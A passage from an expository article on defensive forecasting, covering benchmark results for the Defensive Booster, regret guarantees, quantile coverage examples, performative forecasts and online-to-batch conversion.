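| Random labels | 0.2527 | 0.3437 | 0.2530 | 0.2506 |

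The Defensive Booster has the lowest score on three streams. It is close to the lowest on the mixture and clearly worse on planted decoy, where the unboosted classifier scores 0.0065 because the stream only requires picking out one rule.

These results are much better than the theoretical guarantee. On binary aggregation the edge is 0.16, and with $A = 8$ the bound on the average error is $10{,}000/T$. At 3,000 rounds the bound is about 3.3, which is too large to be informative. The measured average error was 0.0036.

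### Experiments on real data

The real streams are four public data sets, each processed once in its recorded order. The tasks are to predict whether a bank's client subscribes to a deposit, whether the electricity price in New South Wales moves up or down, whether a flight is delayed, and whether an office is occupied. The weak rules are linear functions of 128 numbers computed from the context. The last column gives results for a version of the booster that adapts to change, described below.

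| Stream | Rounds | Best constant forecast | Unboosted regression | Online gradient boosting | Aggregator | Defensive Booster | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 41,188 | 0.100 | 0.0845 | 0.0791 | 0.0790 | 0.0800 | 0.0807 |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 0.244 | 0.1957 | 0.1516 | 0.1006 | 0.0772 | 0.0644 |
| Airlines | 539,383 | 0.247 | 0.2190 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 | 0.2066 |
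| Occupancy | 20,560 | 0.178 | 0.0396 | 0.0159 | 0.0101 | 0.0071 | 0.0069 |

The Defensive Booster wins by a wide margin on Electricity and Occupancy. On Airlines it ties, with less than 0.00006 between the top three methods, and on Bank it is slightly behind. Its score is lower on all four streams than that of the unboosted regression, which is a form of online gradient descent, the method of the previous part. It is not always the best at plain classification. On Electricity, it misclassified 10.8 per cent of rounds and AdaBoost.OL misclassified 10.2 per cent.

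Speed is the clearest advantage. The four ensembles took 20 to 66 times as long per round on artificial and real data. On the real streams, the booster took about 15 microseconds a round and the aggregator about 2,000. The exact times depend on the code, but the number of learners, 1 versus 100, does not.

The large gains on Electricity and Occupancy might partly reflect persistence, since an office that is occupied now will probably be occupied a minute later. A method that keeps correcting recent errors benefits from such runs even when the context does not include information about them. Noarov and Roth did not include a forecaster that repeats the last outcome, so the size of this effect is unknown. They did vary the competing methods' settings on these two streams from a quarter to four times their usual values, and no competitor's score fell below the booster's.

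The booster's first guarantee also holds when outcomes can be any number between 0 and 1. Noarov and Roth compared the booster with online gradient boosting on three time-ordered regression streams, leaving the first tenth of each stream out of the comparison.

| Stream | Typical error, online gradient boosting | Typical error, Defensive Booster | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household appliance energy | 81 Wh | 73 Wh | 18% |
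| Hourly bicycle rentals | 87 rentals | 73 rentals | 29% |
| Hourly motorway traffic | 676 vehicles | 617 vehicles | 17% |

Here "typical error" means root mean squared error. Gradient boosting took 65 to 70 times as long per round. The contexts for these streams do contain past outcomes, such as the value an hour or a day earlier, so persistence is a less likely explanation.

The adaptive version restarts the weak learner at many times, as other methods for changing data do, and ran 16 to 20 copies at once on the real streams. With these restarts, both guarantees hold on every interval of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The adaptive version is about six times slower than the basic booster but 3 to 10 times faster than the 100-learner ensembles. Its improvement on Electricity, from 0.0772 to 0.0644, suggests that the best rule for that stream changes over time.

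Noarov and Roth tested this more directly on the task of recognising one mosquito species from sensor recordings of flight, where a hidden temperature change alters the pattern. Adapting lowered the Brier score from 0.131 to 0.120 on the stream with abrupt changes. It also helped on three of the other four streams, but made the score 0.001 worse on the one with steady gradual change.

### Earlier tests and the state of the evidence

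Researchers began testing defensive forecasting on data almost as soon as the method existed. In *Experiments with the K29 algorithm*, Vovk (2004) ran K29 on "a popular benchmark data set", according to the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's list. In 2010 Shafer and S. Ring wrote a paper on predicting bond yields with defensive forecasting, listed in the references of the blog post *Que-sais je?* (2017). The 2026 experiments do not extend this early work, because their competitors include neither K29 nor any other kernel method.

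In 2012 Masayuki Kumon and colleagues designed a betting strategy for Skeptic that combines a logistic regression with side information, and it did well against the Japan Meteorological Agency's rain forecasts. This suggests that even professional forecasts contain errors that a defensive forecaster could correct. The evidence is indirect because they tested a betting strategy and did not issue forecasts of their own.

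The evidence on real forecasting tasks is thin. All the measured comparisons above come from one paper, whose authors designed the winning method. Each real stream gives a single run, so the small differences on Bank and Airlines may mean little. The competitors use the same weak rules as the booster, which isolates the effect of the algorithm but doesn't show how the booster compares with a large model trained offline for the same task. None of the streams includes professional forecasts, such as a weather service's, which would be the most informative comparator for the rain example.

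## What the guarantee says about the future

The defensive forecasters described so far provably have bounded regret against the comparator class on every sequence, although none of them models the weather or anything else. The argument for this bound has five premises.

1. Before the first round, the forecaster fixes a loss, a comparator class and a feature map.
2. Each outcome becomes known before the next forecast.
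3. In every round, at least one forecast satisfies the defensive condition for both outcomes.
4. Forecasts that satisfy this condition keep the running sum short.
5. A short running sum makes the regret small.

After $T$ rounds, the forecaster's total loss is at most the best comparator's total loss plus the bound. This holds without any assumption about how the outcomes are generated, because the loss depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, and the forecaster chooses each forecast after seeing its past errors.

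The guarantee ensures a low total loss only if some comparator forecasts the coming outcomes well. Perdomo and Recht use a basketball example to show that this premise is separate from the algorithm. Anyone can calculate a player's free-throw success rate so far, but using that rate to forecast the next throw assumes that the player will keep shooting as before, which statistics of past throws cannot confirm.

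### One record, many next forecasts

The bound covers the whole record and implies nothing about tomorrow's forecast. The bound will hold whether or not it rains tomorrow, so it gives no reason to expect either outcome.

Two forecasters with the same past data can make opposite forecasts and keep the same guarantee. If 0 and 1 both satisfy the defensive condition, one can give rain a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1.

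An experiment by Vovk and colleagues shows how far off a single forecast can be. They ran K29 on 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. The forecasts stayed near 0.5 during the random bits and fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose but lingered around 0.5, "as if expecting the process to reverse to the original probability".

In the talk *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, Shafer (2008) described K29 as choosing the probability at which calibration has been best so far. That is probably why K29 returned to forecasts near 0.5 while every outcome was a 1, since it already had a thousand well-balanced rounds there.

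### Reaching a target without looking at the data

Perdomo and Recht give a more extreme example, in which the forecaster predicts a *quantile* instead of a probability. Suppose a river's daily peak is always above 0 and at most 10 metres. Each morning the forecaster announces a level $p_t$. The *coverage* is the share of days on which the water stays at or below the announced level, and the target is $q = 0.9$.

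The forecaster keeps a balance equal to the number of covered days so far minus 0.9 times the number of days elapsed. If the balance is zero or negative, the forecaster announces 10 metres, which always covers the peak. If it is positive, the forecaster announces 0 metres, which never covers it.

| Day | Balance before | Forecast | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 m | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 m | −0.8 |
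| 3 | −0.8 | 10 m | −0.7 |
| … | … | 10 m | … |
| 10 | −0.1 | 10 m | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 10 m | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0 m | −0.8 |

The pattern repeats every ten days, so the coverage after 10,000 days is exactly 90 per cent. The balance never exceeds 0.9 in size, so after $T$ days the coverage is within $0.9/T$ of the target. This is a better rate than the usual $1/\sqrt T$. But the forecaster never looks at the river and could issue the next century's forecasts today, so the forecasts are useless to a town that has to decide when to close its flood gates.

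Vovk and colleagues found a similar case in 2005. If Skeptic only bets that rain is more frequent than the forecasts imply, the defensive forecaster announces a probability of 1 every day. Skeptic never gains anything, but the forecasts give no information about rain.

The proofs are correct in both cases, but the tests are too easy for the guarantees to be worth much.

### Conditional tests

Perdomo and Recht respond with tests that require correct coverage both overall and within chosen groups of days. The forecaster replaces the residual with $\mathbf 1\{y_t \le p_t\} - q$, which is 0.1 on covered days and −0.9 on other days, and multiplies it by a feature vector as before. The features can include an indicator for each of several sets of contexts and forecasts.

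Two such sets are forecasts below 5 metres and forecasts of 5 metres or more. After 10,000 days, the river forecaster above has made 1,000 low forecasts, all of which failed, and 9,000 high ones, all of which held, so the two running sums are −900 and 900. A defensive forecaster that uses both indicators keeps the expected size of each sum below about 100, so it can't follow the ten-day pattern.

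The choice of sets still matters. Suppose the sets depend only on the context, with one for each day of the week. The error function then doesn't depend on $p$, and the search returns only 0 or 10 metres. The forecaster runs a separate ten-week cycle for each day of the week and reaches 90 per cent coverage on all of them, again without using data. The two sets split at 5 metres also have a weakness. If the river never rises above 3 metres, the search mixes forecasts of 0 metres with forecasts at the 5-metre boundary. This problem would show up with narrower bands of forecasts.

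Conditional tests also need an assumption about the outcomes. The new residual jumps when the forecast passes the outcome, so the forecaster has to choose at random between two nearby levels, as with the discontinuous tests for probabilities. This randomization would fail against an opponent who could place the river's peak exactly between those two levels. Perdomo and Recht therefore assume that each peak comes from a distribution that gives any interval of width $w$ probability at most $Lw$, for some constant $L$. The distribution may change every day and depend on the past and on the forecaster's probabilities.

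### When forecasts influence outcomes

The regret bound still holds if outcomes react to the forecast, but it covers only losses on the sequence that occurred. Another forecaster's announcements might have produced a different sequence.

Social scientists have long debated whether forecasts that influence events can be accurate. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts can defeat themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that self-consistent forecasts exist, but they gave no efficient way to find them. Perdomo shows that methods such as K29 find them efficiently. Earlier results of this kind required outcomes to respond smoothly to the forecast, which excludes many real cases. Perdomo's result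 also covers abrupt responses, such as when a school may give extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls below a fixed threshold.

His own example shows why self-consistent forecasts can still be poor. In a bank version of it, suppose depositors react to the announced probability $p$ of a run, and the actual chance of a run is $p + 0.01$ if $p \le 0.5$ and $p - 0.01$ if $p > 0.5$.

A defensive forecaster with the features 1 and $p$ must end up forecasting near 0.5. Given the forecast, the expected value of $r_t(p_t - \tfrac12)$ is $-0.01\,|p_t - \tfrac12|$. Because the running sum stays small relative to the number of rounds, the average of $r_t(p_t - \tfrac12)$ goes to zero. The average distance of the forecasts from 0.5 must then also go to zero, so runs happen about half the time.

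| Constant forecast | Average loss on the sequence that occurred | Average loss if announced every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

No constant forecast does better than 0.5 on the sequence that occurred, so the forecaster's regret per round tends to zero. But a forecaster who had always announced 0 would have lost only 0.01 a round, because the bank would almost never have had a run. Perdomo calls forecasts *performatively stable* if no rule in the class does better on the data the forecasts produce, and *performatively optimal* if no rule in the class would do better on the data that rule would produce. Small correlations between the forecast errors and the right test functions guarantee stability, but in this example the stable forecasts have almost the highest loss possible.

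Optimality under the Brier score isn't enough either. Announcing 1 every day is just as accurate as announcing 0, but it causes a run 99 per cent of the time. A forecaster with this much influence needs a loss that also scores how desirable the outcomes are. Perdomo treats the choice of that loss as a separate question.

### When the data are independent draws

The regret bound applies to new cases if we also assume that the pairs $(x_t, y_t)$ are independent draws from one distribution. The method for extending the bound this way is called *online-to-batch conversion*.

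Run the forecaster on $n$ examples. In round $t$, the search would have returned some forecast for any context, so it defines a rule $f_t$ from contexts to forecasts. Save all $n$ rules. For a new context $x$, pick one of them uniformly at random and announce its forecast. If $R(n)$ is the regret bound, the expected Brier score of this forecast satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\big(y - f_I(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \min_{q\in\mathcal Q} \mathbb E\,\big(y - q(x)\big)^2 + \frac{R(n)}{n},$$

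where $I$ is the random index and the expectation also covers the draw of the examples.

The rule $f_t$ depends only on the first $t-1$ examples, so example $t$ is as new to it as any future case. The loss in round $t$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected loss of $f_t$ on a new case. It follows that a rule chosen uniformly at random from the $n$ rounds has an expected loss on a new case equal to the forecaster's expected average loss during the run. By the regret bound, the forecaster's average loss is at most $R(n)/n$ above that of any fixed comparator. A fixed comparator's expected average loss is its expected loss on a new case, so the randomly chosen rule's expected loss on a new case is at most $R(n)/n$ above the comparator's.

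For linear rules with $W = B = 1$, the excess is at most $4/\sqrt n$, or 0.04 with 10,000 examples. For 1,000 experts the bound is 0.00035, and Perdomo and Recht point out that no method can improve on the order $1/n$. These bounds hold on average over possible data sets. Perdomo and Recht's version that holds with 95 per cent probability uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to add a term for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. For 1,000 experts that term is 0.065, which is almost all of the bound.

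The forecaster needs all $n$ rules because the last one may be bad. With only the constant feature, for example, K29 can end up repeating the previous outcome. If each outcome is 1 with probability 0.3, every saved rule forecasts 0 or 1, and a randomly chosen one has an expected loss of 0.42. The average of the saved forecasts is about 0.3, which has an expected loss of 0.21, the best possible. Under the Brier score, averaging the forecasts is never worse than picking one at random, because it lowers the expected loss by exactly the variance of the forecasts.

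Perdomo extends the conversion to forecasts that influence outcomes. The contexts must still be independent draws, and people must respond to a given context and forecast in the same way throughout. For 100 test functions, his bound on the average error, which holds with 95 per cent probability, is about 0.21 after 10,000 examples and 0.021 after a million. The forecaster has to pick one of the saved rules at random. It can't average their forecasts, because the average is a new forecast and may cause different outcomes.

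Even with independent draws, the guarantee holds only on average over new cases. A forecast of 0.7 for one morning may still be far from the chance of rain on mornings exactly like it.

### Bookkeeping or good forecasting

In Perdomo and Recht's reading, the forecaster chooses probabilities to correct past errors, and any usefulness the forecasts have for the future comes from the baseline. They conclude that, if prediction is possible at all, "good prediction is merely a matter of diligent bookkeeping". It remains uncertain whether the chosen measure captures what people need.

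Vovk and Shafer instead ask what makes a probability forecast good. Their answer is that nobody gets rich by betting at the announced prices. Shafer proposes a *quasi-universal* test, which averages strategies that bet against all the failures that matter in practice, such as poor calibration at any forecast level or in any kind of context. A defensive forecaster can withstand this test on every sequence. Vovk and Shafer's 2003 paper is titled "Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible".

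Shafer thinks that defensive forecasting makes the search for chance mechanisms unnecessary. In his view, anyone can give valid probabilities for any event that belongs to a series, however the series arises, so "the idea of a chance mechanism adds nothing". By 1960 the statistician Jerzy Neyman was describing science as a search for such mechanisms. His description excluded events that have no numerical probability, although Andrei Kolmogorov, John Maynard Keynes and Ronald Fisher all believed that there are such events.

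This claim has limits, some of which Shafer states himself. The probabilities are valid only relative to the series. A bank's failure belongs both to the series of all banks this year and to the series of that bank's own years, and the two may give different forecasts that are equally valid. In the 2008 talk, Shafer accepted that when no single series is the obvious choice, one has to weigh the evidence by means other than probability theory. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) proves that Vovk and Shafer's randomised result also requires forecasts of ever-increasing precision. If the precision is fixed, then for any given method there is a test that it fails.

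Shafer and Perdomo and Recht accept the same theorems but disagree about what makes a forecast good. If wet and dry days alternate, forecasts near 0.5 can be valid in Shafer's sense against the tests used, while Perdomo and Recht take them to show that the baseline is poor. Adding a feature for even days satisfies both sides, so the disagreement matters most when nobody knows which feature is missing.

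Shafer's remark about chance mechanisms is harder to accept in full, because with independent draws the saved rules from the online-to-batch conversion work on new cases without further correction, whereas a defensive forecaster on an arbitrary sequence has to keep seeing the outcomes. The regret bound doesn't help someone who must issue forecasts today for every day of next year. Shafer (2010) makes a similar distinction in *Betting interpretations of probability*. He holds that good forecasting is possible under repetition with feedback, but reserves "causal" for probabilities that pass long-run tests without feedback.
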